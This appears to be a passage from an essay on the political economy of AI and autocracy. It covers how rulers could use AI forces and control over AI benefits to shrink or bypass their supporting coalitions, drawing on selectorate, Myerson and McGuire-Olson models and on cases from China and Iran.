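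When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), the security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to events. To rule out a common cause of both, such as rapid local growth, the researchers repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

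It is harder to find out whether the technology works. The places that buy most of it are the places with most unrest, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at weather that tends to bring people out, and asked whether it had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. Let A be a prefecture's stock of such contracts, in standard deviations above the average. The effect of this weather on unrest is then

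0.92 − 0.23 × A

The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter less, in one that is one standard deviation above average. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by more than half, while an increase in cameras alone made no difference.

The evidence for the one-quarter figure is not very strong. The 0.23 estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level in the main version of the test, although it is significant at the 5 percent level in versions that control for population differences. The technology was also not assigned at random, and a competent local government might both buy more AI and have fewer protests. But AI contracts with other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect of this kind, and neither did past unrest, which makes government competence a less likely explanation.

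Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs. This is a small case of what Forethought describes, but AI probably replaced the work of patrol officers, who were never part of a winning coalition. Insiders remove dictators more often than crowds do, and facial recognition cameras that identify protesters are of little use against a disloyal defense minister. Beraja and colleagues say their results don't mean that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and their data end in 2020, before large language models were widely used.

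The companies also gained. Within two years of a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, and some of the extra software was for commercial customers. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. The study found no sign that companies without contracts suffered. In this industry, buying AI for political control and developing AI for the market went together, which weakens the hope that a ruler who pursues control will lose innovation.

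### What supporters stand to lose

Personal command over powerful AI may benefit a ruler at his supporters' expense. In the selectorate model, a leader who supplies only private goods pays each supporter R/S, however many supporters he has. If the coalition shrinks, supporters who remain in it therefore get the same as before, while those who are dropped get nothing.

Suppose AI allows a ruler to manage with 100 supporters instead of 1,000 and raises his revenue from R to R′. Nobody knows in advance who will be dropped. Each supporter has a one in ten chance of staying, so his expected share changes from R/S to R′/(10S). The supporter gains only if R′ is more than ten times R. In general, revenue must grow by a factor greater than the old coalition size divided by the new one.

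The ruler does not need such an increase. The figures below assume that 5,000 people could plausibly serve in the coalition and that revenue today is $10 billion.

| | Ruler keeps | Each supporter who stays gets | Average for the original 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 supporters, revenue $10 billion | $8 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| 100 supporters, revenue $10 billion | $9.8 billion | $2 million | $200,000 |
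| 100 supporters, revenue $50 billion | $49 billion | $10 million | $1 million |
| 100 supporters, revenue $100 billion | $98 billion | $20 million | $2 million |

If revenue grows fivefold, the ruler has six times as much money as before, while his original supporters have on average half as much. He can therefore gain greatly from a project that is a terrible bet for the people he needs to carry it out.

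The threshold of ten applies to people who don't mind risk. If supporters instead value money by its square root, so that four times the pay is worth only twice as much to them, revenue would have to grow more than a hundredfold. The calculation also treats leaving a dictator's inner circle as only a loss of pay, when it can mean prison or death.

The threshold could rise or fall with the size of the selectorate. If only 500 people had the skills to serve in the new coalition of 100, its members would be as hard to replace as the old supporters were. Each would get ten times as much from the same revenue, and any increase in revenue would make the gamble worth taking. If AI instead made supporters easier to replace by doubling the pool to 10,000, the threshold would rise to twenty.

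Some supporters will usually know more than others about their prospects. A security chief who expects to run the new systems gains from any rise in revenue, while an infantry general who expects to be among the first removed loses however large the rise is. If supporters believe that holding back carries a 50% chance of losing everything to a foreign rival, a little more than a fivefold rise in revenue is enough to win them over.

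The ruler could try to end the conflict by promising to keep paying all one thousand. They would then have to decide whether to believe him.

### When supporters can stop a ruler

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue and must occasionally fight off a challenger. He needs captains to fight for him, and they do so because he has promised to pay them afterwards. Between battles he doesn't need them, so he is tempted to keep the money he promised them.

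In Myerson's example, revenue is 90 a year (the unit of time is illustrative), a challenger arrives every five years on average, and the ruler has 30 captains who get 2.5 each. The ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, keeping his promises is worth 100 to him, while breaking them and taking all 90 until the next challenger throws him out is worth 360. He will therefore cheat unless he would be punished for it. The captains need what Myerson calls a court, a place where they meet, learn how the ruler has treated each of them and can bring him down at once if he cheats anyone. Cheating then gains him nothing, so his promises become credible. A ruler without a court can't recruit a single captain against rivals of normal strength.

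The ruler in this example gives away 83 percent of his revenue, whereas a ruler with easily replaced supporters in the selectorate model keeps nearly everything. Myerson's ruler gives away more because his captains have to fight, and they will do it only if the pay makes up for the risk. Supporters who do dangerous work that nobody else can do are expensive, and AI forces might replace them.

AI could undermine the captains' position even if the ruler kept them. Suppose they can't depose him but can refuse to help at the next challenge. Myerson proves that the fraction of revenue the ruler can then credibly pay is at most

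p × λ/(δ + λ)

where p is his chance of winning a battle, λ is the expected number of challenges a year and δ is the rate at which he discounts the future. With even odds and a discount rate of 5 percent, the limit is 40 percent of revenue if a challenge comes every five years. If surveillance and AI forces frighten off challengers so that one comes only every fifty years, it falls to 14 percent. The safer the ruler is, the less his promises are worth.

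Myerson also points out that the court has to control recruitment, because a ruler who can always find new supporters has no reason to reward the old ones. If his supporters were AI systems, a ruler could make as many copies of them as his chips could run.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible ruled by terrorising their own courtiers, which is hard to reconcile with this theory. Myerson treats them as exceptions that required early supporters to misjudge the man they were helping. He argues that such tyrannies should be rare because nobody would knowingly help an arbitrary tyrant to power, and because every regime eventually faces a crisis in which it needs its captains' willing efforts. AI forces could remove the second reason. The first would still apply for as long as the ruler needed people to build and install the systems, so his supporters have the most leverage before the systems work.

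In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik models this struggle over time. A dictator uses his position to gain power at his coalition's expense, and the coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup. The threat restrains him in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established dictatorship he has become too strong for it to work. Personal command over powerful AI could turn a contested dictatorship into an established one, and it would then be too late for supporters to object.

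They may also distrust one another too much to act. *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses this problem in a model where any group with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else, and where no promise is binding. If a ruler has a power of 10 and his three ministers have 5, 4 and 3, the ministers together have 12 out of 22, enough to expel him. Each minister might worry about being expelled next. But if two ministers expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker won't take part. The three are therefore safe with each other and can move against the ruler. He can't save himself by offering one of them a partnership, because he would be strong enough to expel his partner once the other two were gone.

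Now suppose an AI force raises the ruler's power from 10 to 13. He has more than half of the new total of 25, and the ministers can do nothing. They had to act before he reached 12. If his power grows slowly and visibly, they have a reason and the time to stop him, but if it jumps suddenly, they have no chance to. They also have to know how strong he is, and counting regiments is much easier than checking whose orders an AI system will follow.

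Formal institutions could help other members of the elite keep watch on the ruler. Boix and Svolik (2009) observe that even dictatorships without parties or legislatures often have a politburo or ruling council that may restrain the leader. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state that could make them real challengers. By this test, a committee that only received reports on the ruler's AI systems would not constrain him. Its members would need to control something he couldn't do without, such as the data centers or a separate AI force.

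### Would a lead in AI be decisive?

The argument so far assumes that advanced AI would give its owner overwhelming power. Whether it would give one country such power over others is very much in dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against Racing to AGI* that winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) might not let a country dominate the losers completely. They also argue that racing would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability. Nuclear weapons make domination doubtful because a country that can still retaliate after an attack has a powerful way to refuse a rival's terms. The rival's better software wouldn't change that unless it could disable the weapons.

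Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, raise a different doubt, about speed. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work as well as buy the motors. On this view, a new capability in the laboratory takes a long time to change how large organisations operate, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Armies are such organisations, so while a government was still testing its AI forces, rivals could catch up and its generals would remain indispensable.

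One reply is that AI could speed up its own development. According to Forethought, a leading project whose AI could do AI research might pull far ahead of its competitors, and each system might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At the slower rate, a six-month lead would amount to about fifteen years of thinking. That figure exaggerates the value of the lead, because the country would still have only six months to build factories, test weapons and train units. Forethought also expects military competition to push governments into adopting AI quickly. This is a fair objection to the analogy with factories, because a factory owner who adopted electricity late lost some profit, whereas a government that falls behind may fear losing a war.

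The evidence from 2026 supports those who doubt that a lead in AI would last. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about half a year behind closed ones in cybersecurity, which has obvious military uses. If leads were becoming permanent, this would be a likely place to see it. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies may have stronger models that they haven't released. A country with many more chips could also have a large advantage even if everybody had the same model, because it could run many more copies. How much a government could do with half a year's lead is unknown, and depends more on how quickly it can put new systems to use than on how good they are.

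However, a ruler doesn't need a lead over other countries to control his own. He only has to be stronger than his ministers and citizens, who have no nuclear weapons, and he may be able to deny them the best systems. The Chinese police, for example, bought their facial recognition from ordinary companies, some of which sold similar products abroad. Doubts about international dominance should therefore worry a ruler's supporters more than the ruler. If AI brings in no extra revenue from abroad but lets him drop 900 of his 1,000 supporters, he gains $1.8 billion a year in the example above, and the 1,000 lose nine tenths of their income on average. Slow adoption would protect them much better than a stalemate between countries, because the ruler would still need them.

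## Which benefits of AI abundance can be withheld

A ruler can keep command of an AI force to himself, but keeping the benefits of AI abundance from everyone else looks much harder, since even companies that invent new products usually capture very little of their value. A company can still choose who its customers are, even when they get most of the product's value, though how easily it can do so varies greatly by product.

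### Users receive most of the value

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 percent of the social value of their innovations in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep part of the saving as extra profit, while the rest reaches customers through lower prices. Nordhaus inferred the split from productivity, prices and profits across the economy, without tracing individual inventions. He put the innovators' initial share at about 7 percent and judged that their extra profits faded by about 20 percent a year, which would reduce that share to 2.3 percent after five years and to less than 1 percent after ten.

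The 2.2 percent estimate is an average, and the maker of a single very successful product can capture far more. Much productivity growth comes from things no company can own, such as better management. The estimate also comes from a country with competition law and expiring patents. In Tunisia, where the president signed decrees that kept out his family's competitors, customers probably received less.

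Early estimates for generative AI show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each amount, the researchers estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. With 115.3 million adult users, the annual total is

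$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion

This is consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay. The paper compares it with $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives $172 billion, up from $112 billion a year earlier, although the paper gives $116 billion for the earlier date. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the July 2026 survey raised the total to $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, but the value each of them placed on the tools had fallen slightly. For 2024, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a surplus of $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of American revenue, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

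These figures rest on an online survey of people who chose to take part. The $14.2 billion is also out of date, because it comes from a July 2025 forecast. Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, though that includes sales to businesses. Users probably still get most of the value, but the gap has narrowed.

Users also differ widely in how much they value AI. Half would give it up for a month for $11.40 or less, while 12 percent refused even $500. If each refusal is counted as $500, that 12 percent accounts for $60 of the $124.50 average. A ruler could therefore cut off most users with little loss to each, as long as the heaviest users kept their access.

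Brynjolfsson's group and Nordhaus both measured how sellers and buyers divide the value when sellers want customers. But a ruler who shuts people out for political reasons doesn't need to profit from it.

### What can be withheld, and for how long

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. When a ruler withholds a rival good from one person, more is therefore left for his supporters. He saves nothing by withholding a non-rival good, so he needs another reason to do it, such as making his supporters dependent on him.

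| Benefit | Rival? | Who can exclude others, and how | Main cost of excluding | How long exclusion can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | No | The discoverer, by secrecy, but only before publication | Outsiders can't correct it or build on it | Until someone leaks or rediscovers it |
| Open-weight models | The weights no, the chips that run them yes | The developer or its government before release; afterwards, whoever controls the chips | Lost users and influence abroad | Until someone else releases a comparable model |
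| Hosted AI services | Only when computing power is scarce | The company or its government, through accounts, export rules and rationed computing power | Lost sales | Until competitors catch up |
| Medicines | Doses yes, formulas no | Patent holders, regulators and health services | Illness, smuggling and anger | Up to 20 years from filing under a patent; longer if copying is hard |
| Energy | Yes | The grid operator, by disconnection | Lost production | As long as people depend on the grid |
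| Robot-made goods | Yes | Factory owners, or a government that bans imports and licenses factories | Lost sales and black markets | As long as few people own robots |
| Public safety | Policing yes, disease control and defense mostly no | The government, through where it sends police | Crime and disease spread to favored districts | Indefinitely for policing, briefly for epidemics |

**Knowledge** is the hardest benefit to withhold, but it can still be kept secret for years. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way to send coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but three researchers at MIT published the same method in 1977, and it became a basis of secure commerce on the internet. GCHQ received no public credit until 1997. If AI makes rediscovery faster, such secrets should not last as long.

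**Open-weight models**, once released, resemble published knowledge, except that running them takes computing power. A model with two trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory even when compressed, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most citizens would need a company to run it for them, and their government can regulate that company.

China's government has so far chosen to allow open-weight releases. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). That October, his government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would cover models with at least two trillion parameters trained on "important data", as well as models that rank among the world's top ten.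 Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler procedures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final.

China's draft AI export controls do not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). If the rules stopped a company from releasing a model's weights but let it sell access, foreigners could still use the model, though Beijing or the company could later cut them off.

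Hosted AI services are easy to cut off. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for all customers because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice.

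Two weeks later the government let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, including American organizations that defend critical infrastructure. The law firm Mayer Brown questions the order's legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq). The Commerce Department had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer also sued over the order. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 but can reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

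For those two and a half weeks, customers could still use Anthropic's other models and its competitors' products, so the order took away a lead in capability without cutting anyone off from AI altogether. A similar order could do much more damage in a country whose citizens had no alternatives.

*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) describes the use of AI models as excludable but not strictly rival. An extra user mainly adds energy and data costs. When chips are scarce, though, one person's long task can delay another's, and a government can then favor its supporters by reserving computing power for them.

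Anyone can copy a medicine's formula, but each dose can treat only one patient. Patents limit copying only where governments enforce them. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves in 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered a year of combined HIV treatment for $350. Brand-name drugs then cost more than $10,000 a year in rich countries. Treatments made from living cells are harder to copy because the manufacturer's experience matters as much as the formula. The Chinese draft would restrict exports of some cell and gene-therapy platforms, along with production technology for certain advanced solar modules.

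**Energy and robot-made goods** are rival, so a ruler can give his supporters more by giving others less. He can disconnect a district from the grid, but he can't easily cut off a household that already has solar panels and a battery. Robot-made goods become less useful as rewards as their prices fall, because a supporter won't risk much for a refrigerator that his neighbor can buy for a day's wages. To keep such goods useful as rewards, the ruler would have to keep them expensive for everyone else.

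A government can withhold some **public safety** benefits but not others. It can send more patrols to loyal neighborhoods, but it can't protect them from an epidemic while infection spreads through the rest of the city. Repairing a flaw in widely used software also protects people who never supported the government. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis expect sharing defensive AI to be less risky than sharing many other kinds, but governments may refuse to share strategically important models.

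### Iran turns internet access into a club good

To turn a public good into a club good, a ruler has to cut off open access and then sell or grant access to people he chooses. Iran did this with the internet in 2026. When the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, the government cut most of the country off from the global network. In April it introduced "Internet Pro", which gave state bodies and approved businesses wider access while the public stayed on a domestic network, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). A professor quoted in Gulf News' *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on* had reliable access only on campus, although some of his colleagues had been offered Internet Pro.

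ASL19 (2026) argues that the passes let the authorities prolong the shutdown, because important businesses could keep working. Selective access therefore lowers the ruler's cost of excluding everyone else. Even so, IODA cites an estimated cost of $40 million a day, which would come to about $3.5 billion over the 88-day blackout.

The government also couldn't stop the passes from being resold. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users for *The price of access*. Before the war, a gigabyte of uncensored access cost about 100,000 rials, and during it informal sellers charged between 4 million and 7 million. Much of the profit from scarcity thus went to middlemen, some of whom may have had official connections. Gulf News' *Digital bomb* reports public anger over the resale of privileged SIM cards and criticism from labor unions and lawyers. Even the president's office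 called unequal access unfair.

Iran's government partly restored the internet in late May, but the paid passes appear to have continued, according to a specialist quoted in DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). A similar scheme for AI would need fewer controls because users of a hosted service already have accounts, but it would still need a ban on foreign services and some control over who runs open-weight models.

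### Rationing a life-extending treatment

Suppose AI designs a treatment that adds ten healthy years to a person's life. A year's dose costs $50 to make, and the ruler gives it only to his coalition. As in the earlier example, he has revenue R of $10 billion, a coalition W of 1,000 supporters and a pool S of 5,000 people who could do their jobs. Without the treatment, he must pay each supporter R/S, or $2 million a year.

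Let the treatment be worth v to each supporter, and suppose that a challenger would ration it too. A supporter who deserts then has only a W/S chance of receiving it, while a loyal one is certain to. The ruler can reduce each cash payment to

R/S − (1 − W/S)v

If v is $500,000 a year, the payment to each supporter falls from $2 million to $1.6 million. With 1,000 supporters, the ruler saves $400 million a year, and the doses cost him $50,000.

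A challenger who promised to publish the formula would eliminate this saving. A deserter would then get the treatment whether or not he joined the new coalition, so the challenger's offer would rise to R/S + v, and the ruler would have to pay $2 million in cash again. Publishing costs the challenger almost nothing and can't be undone, which makes the promise easier to believe than a promise of future pay. But he has to obtain the formula first, and he might prefer to ration the treatment himself once in power.

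Withholding the treatment also reduces the ruler's revenue, because workers are less healthy. He keeps 80 percent of any new revenue, so if patients pay for their own doses, releasing the treatment would make up for the lost saving once it raised revenue by $500 million, or 5 percent. If it raised revenue by more than that, releasing it would make him richer, even if no challenger threatened to publish it.

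The ruler would also struggle to keep the treatment from being copied. If 20,000 people make, deliver and guard it, he may have to treat them and their relatives too, because a guard with a dying mother has a strong reason to steal a dose. With four relatives each, that makes 100,000 patients. Their doses would cost only $5 million, but any one of them could pass a sample to a foreign laboratory. If the treatment is a simple pill, a chemist could probably work out what is in it.

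Rationing a medical treatment is most useful to the ruler if patients need a new dose every year, because he can stop treating anyone who defects. He couldn't do this with a single injection that lasts for life. A treatment grown from each patient's own cells would also be much harder to smuggle than a pill. Even then, rationing would fail if another country offered the treatment to defectors.

The people left out would also care far more than the typical chatbot user who would accept $11.40 a month. A ruler might try to hide the treatment from them, but his supporters must know about it if it is to win their loyalty, and after twenty years the public would notice who wasn't aging. He could defend rationing for a while by claiming that doses were scarce or still experimental, but few people would believe him once other countries were making the treatment for $50.

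### Non-excludable by nature or by choice

Some benefits are non-excludable by nature, such as a formula that thousands of people have copied or the safety that comes from stopping an epidemic. Cheap AI services and downloadable models, however, are widely available because companies compete for users and governments allow them to. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times. People would keep those copies if policy changed, but future models might never be released in the same way. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the Chinese proposal as showing that Beijing can stop such releases, even though it isn't doing so now.

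Competition protects users only while the competitors act separately. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so a single government that withholds its companies' models gains months at most. If the United States and China both restricted new releases, people elsewhere would keep the models they already had but could wait years for better ones.

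## A ruler's stake in broadly shared growth

A ruler who keeps a medicine or an AI service from the public loses the tax on any extra income people would have earned with it. McGuire and Olson (1996) built a theory of dictatorship on this observation in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. Their theory is the main rival to selectorate theory because it implies that even a ruler with very few supporters has a selfish reason to want a prosperous country.

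Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, illustrated a ruler's stake in growth with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed heavily, but most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, but one who stays gains more by taking only part, because people who keep some of what they produce go on producing. He also gains from keeping order and providing other public goods that raise incomes, since he collects a share of the increase. Olson calls this stake an encompassing interest, and it grows with the ruler's share of national income.

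The size of the coalition hardly matters here. In the earlier example, a leader with a thousand supporters refused to buy a $1 billion public good that was worth $10 billion to the country. Suppose the $10 billion came as higher taxable incomes and he took half in tax. He would get back $5 billion for his $1 billion, so he would buy the good even if he cared about no one it helped. If he had to pass on 20 percent of the profit to his supporters, he would still be $3.2 billion richer.

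This works only for benefits that raise taxable income. A treatment that lets people work ten more years would increase the ruler's tax revenue, but one that only made their retirement more comfortable would not.

### How much to tax and how much to spend

Higher taxes discourage work and investment, so the ruler stops raising them at the rate that brings in the most revenue. If national income is proportional to (1 − t)^e, where t is the tax rate and e measures how strongly people respond to it, that rate is

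t = 1/(1 + e)

In *The Economic Burden of Taxation*, Niskanen used American data for 1964 to 1999 to estimate e at about 0.75 in the short run and 1.2 in the long run. Those values would put the rate at 57 and 45 percent, respectively. The estimates are rough because much besides taxes changed in the United States over those years.

Suppose e is 1, so that the ruler charges 50 percent, and that national income in billions of dollars is

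40 × √G × (1 − t)

where G is spending on public goods, also in billions. His revenue is then 10√G. He spends more on public goods until an extra dollar brings in only one dollar of tax, which happens when G reaches 25. National income is then $100 billion. He collects $50 billion, spends half of it on public goods and keeps the other half. The last dollar of public spending raised national income by two dollars, and in general he stops when it raises income by 1/t. The country would gain from further spending, but he would not.

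People who run the government and also earn money in the market have a larger stake in the economy. If they earn a fraction F of market income, their share of national income before paying for public goods is

F + (1 − F)t

according to McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*. High taxes now reduce their own earnings as well as other people's. The same example gives these results:

| | A ruler with no market income | A group earning a fifth of market income | A group earning a third or more |
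|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rate | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Spending on public goods | $25 billion | $39 billion | $56 billion |
| National income | $100 billion | $156 billion | $225 billion |
| What the rulers take for themselves | $25 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Market income left after tax | $50 billion | $98 billion | $169 billion |

The threshold of a third depends on the numbers in the example, but McGuire and Olson prove that a majority that earns a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself. So how a ruler's supporters earn their living can matter more than how many there are. For example, a thousand factory owners have more reason to hold down his taxes than a million officials who live on his payments.

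*Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (McGuire 2015) shows that a selfish ruler may even spend more on public goods than an ideal democracy would. If his taxes make people so poor that they work longer hours, public investment becomes more productive and he collects the proceeds, but the people are still worse off despite the extra spending.

The ruler also profits from growth that he can't withhold from anyone. If AI made everybody in the example 10 percent more productive, he would spend more on public goods out of self-interest, and both national income and incomes after tax would rise by 21 percent. His own surplus would go from $25 billion to $30.25 billion.

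A ruler who gains from shared growth at home can still be aggressive abroad, and may welcome that growth precisely because it pays for a contest for dominance. Olson notes that an autocrat's palaces cost a country far less than his pursuit of military power, prestige and territory.

### A ruler who expects to fall

The ruler's encompassing interest is weaker the sooner he expects to lose power. By Olson's rule, he seizes any asset worth more than the tax he expects it to yield during the rest of his time in power. Ignoring interest rates, a factory worth $100 million that pays $5 million a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to last thirty years, but not from one who expects to last ten.

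Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a condition for the whole economy. The ruler in that paper is an AI far more capable than people, but the reasoning applies equally to a human dictator. Suppose he can collect $25 billion in tax every year. Alternatively, he can seize $100 billion now and get $10 billion a year afterwards from people who no longer have much reason to work. Let δ be the weight he gives to next year's money relative to this year's. He prefers taxes if

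δ × (100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 25

so δ must be at least 0.83. A ruler who sees a one in five chance of losing power each year has a δ of at most 0.8, and he seizes the $100 billion. Olson concludes that autocracies will rarely perform well for more than a generation, because nobody can be sure who will succeed the ruler.

### Growth that could bring a ruler down

A ruler may also prevent growth that would make him richer if he thinks it could cost him his position. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, model this fear. New technology can create new sources of wealth and new groups of people, over whom a ruler's old advantages count for less. In a simplified version of their argument, let g be the proportion by which an innovation would raise the ruler's income. Let q₁ be his chance of keeping power if he allows it and q₀ his chance if he blocks it. He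 blocks it when

q₀ > q₁ × (1 + g)

In the example above, where the innovation brings a 21 percent gain, a ruler who is certain to keep power by blocking it will do so if allowing it means more than a 17 percent chance of losing power.

Very secure rulers and very insecure ones both have little reason to block innovation. A firmly entrenched ruler has almost the same chance of survival either way, so he allows the innovation and profits from it. A ruler who already faces strong competition may lose office if he blocks growth. The rulers likely to block innovation are those who have few competitors now and expect it to create some. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that a foreign threat makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. Larger rewards from holding office make blocking more attractive.

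Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back. Both empires were slow to build railways, partly because their rulers feared social upheaval. Russia changed course after its defeat in the Crimean War, freeing the serfs in 1861 and building railways much faster. These cases illustrate the theory well but hardly test it, since Acemoglu and Robinson already knew how each had turned out.

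*Guarding the Guardians* reaches the more hopeful conclusion that new technology can give rulers more reason to share power. Sharing power can make their promises to respect other people's rights believable, because more people will then defend the existing order. Rulers have more to gain from such promises when technology raises the return on investment. But a ruler whose own companies build the data centers has far fewer investors to reassure.

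Powerful, widely available AI tools might help a ruler's opponents organise, while systems under his own command would make him safer. He therefore has good reason to develop AI but restrict who may use it, even if that slows growth. Iran's government accepted similar economic harm when it shut down the internet during wartime.

### If workers no longer fund the state

McGuire and Olson's ruler needs a productive population because his income comes from taxing it. Most governments today are in a similar position. In 2022, the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got an average of only 11.5 percent of their revenue from corporate taxes. The rest came largely from people's work and spending. Educated and healthy people earn more, so governments recover some of what they spend on schools and hospitals through taxes.

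According to an argument known as the intelligence curse, AI will remove this reason to invest in people. If AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, governments and companies will get their income from machines, and ordinary people will lose their wages and the bargaining power that comes from being needed. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to develop worse than countries with more varied economies.

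Suppose a ruler taxes earnings at 50 percent, and each dollar he spends on schools adds $5 to what the pupils later earn, so he gets back $2.50. If competition from AI reduces the added earnings to $1.50, he gets back only 75 cents and closes the schools, even though they are still worth more than they cost. A power station that supplies data centers remains a good investment for him.

Carvalho makes a similar argument about elites in general. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, they gave up wealth and power partly because they needed workers and partly because they feared strikes and revolution. AI could weaken both motives, and elites would then have no reason to support a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Cheap AI wouldn't solve this problem, because workers lose their economic value however many companies sell the machines that replace them.

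Carvalho also describes how the decline could reinforce itself. A student who learns that an AI system outperforms 85 percent of programmers has less reason to learn programming, so the next generation of programmers is weaker and easier to replace. In an extreme case that he considers unlikely, rich families might use robots to make everything they want on their own land, leaving no sales or wages for a government to tax.

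*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that nobody has to plan such a change. States have served their citizens partly because they needed them to pay taxes, work and cooperate, including as soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over each of these roles, citizens lose influence over the state without anyone seizing power.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Oil production needs few workers, and whoever controls the wells collects the money. AI could come to resemble oil in both respects. It might be worse in one way, because income from AI could keep growing, while oil runs out. Governments that expect to lose their oil income have a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

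Oil keeps its value because nobody can copy it, whereas a lead in AI models fades within months. Chips, energy and land are more like oil. If competition makes AI services cheap, much of the gain goes to the people who use them, and a ruler who wants a share has to tax them. The intelligence curse therefore requires both capable AI and an economy in which most income goes to owners of machines and scarce resources, whom the ruler can tax or replace.

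Thompson gives a reason to expect that people will still produce something worth taxing. Even if an AI were better than people at everything, its time would be more valuable on some tasks than on others, so it would gain by leaving the rest to people. This is comparative advantage, which also explains why a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. It can keep people in work, but not necessarily at a decent wage, because nobody will pay a person $100 for a day's work that a robot can do for $10.

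Thompson also points out that no ruler can steal what people haven't yet produced. By making only enough for themselves, people might force even an all-powerful ruler to pay in advance. This wouldn't work if he didn't want anything they make.

Other critics doubt the evidence on oil itself. Supporters of the resource curse theory often contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the two countries differ in so many ways that the contrast is weak evidence about the effects of oil. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found its oil. The comparison is more useful as a warning about timing, because a country is probably much safer if citizens control the government before the new income arrives.

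### Dictators who pay pensions

Autocrats sometimes spend heavily on their people even when they don't need their taxes. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both poor in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, each was ruled by a single autocrat and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that such differences arose because rulers who feared a revolt paid for welfare, though a comparison of two countries can't establish the cause.

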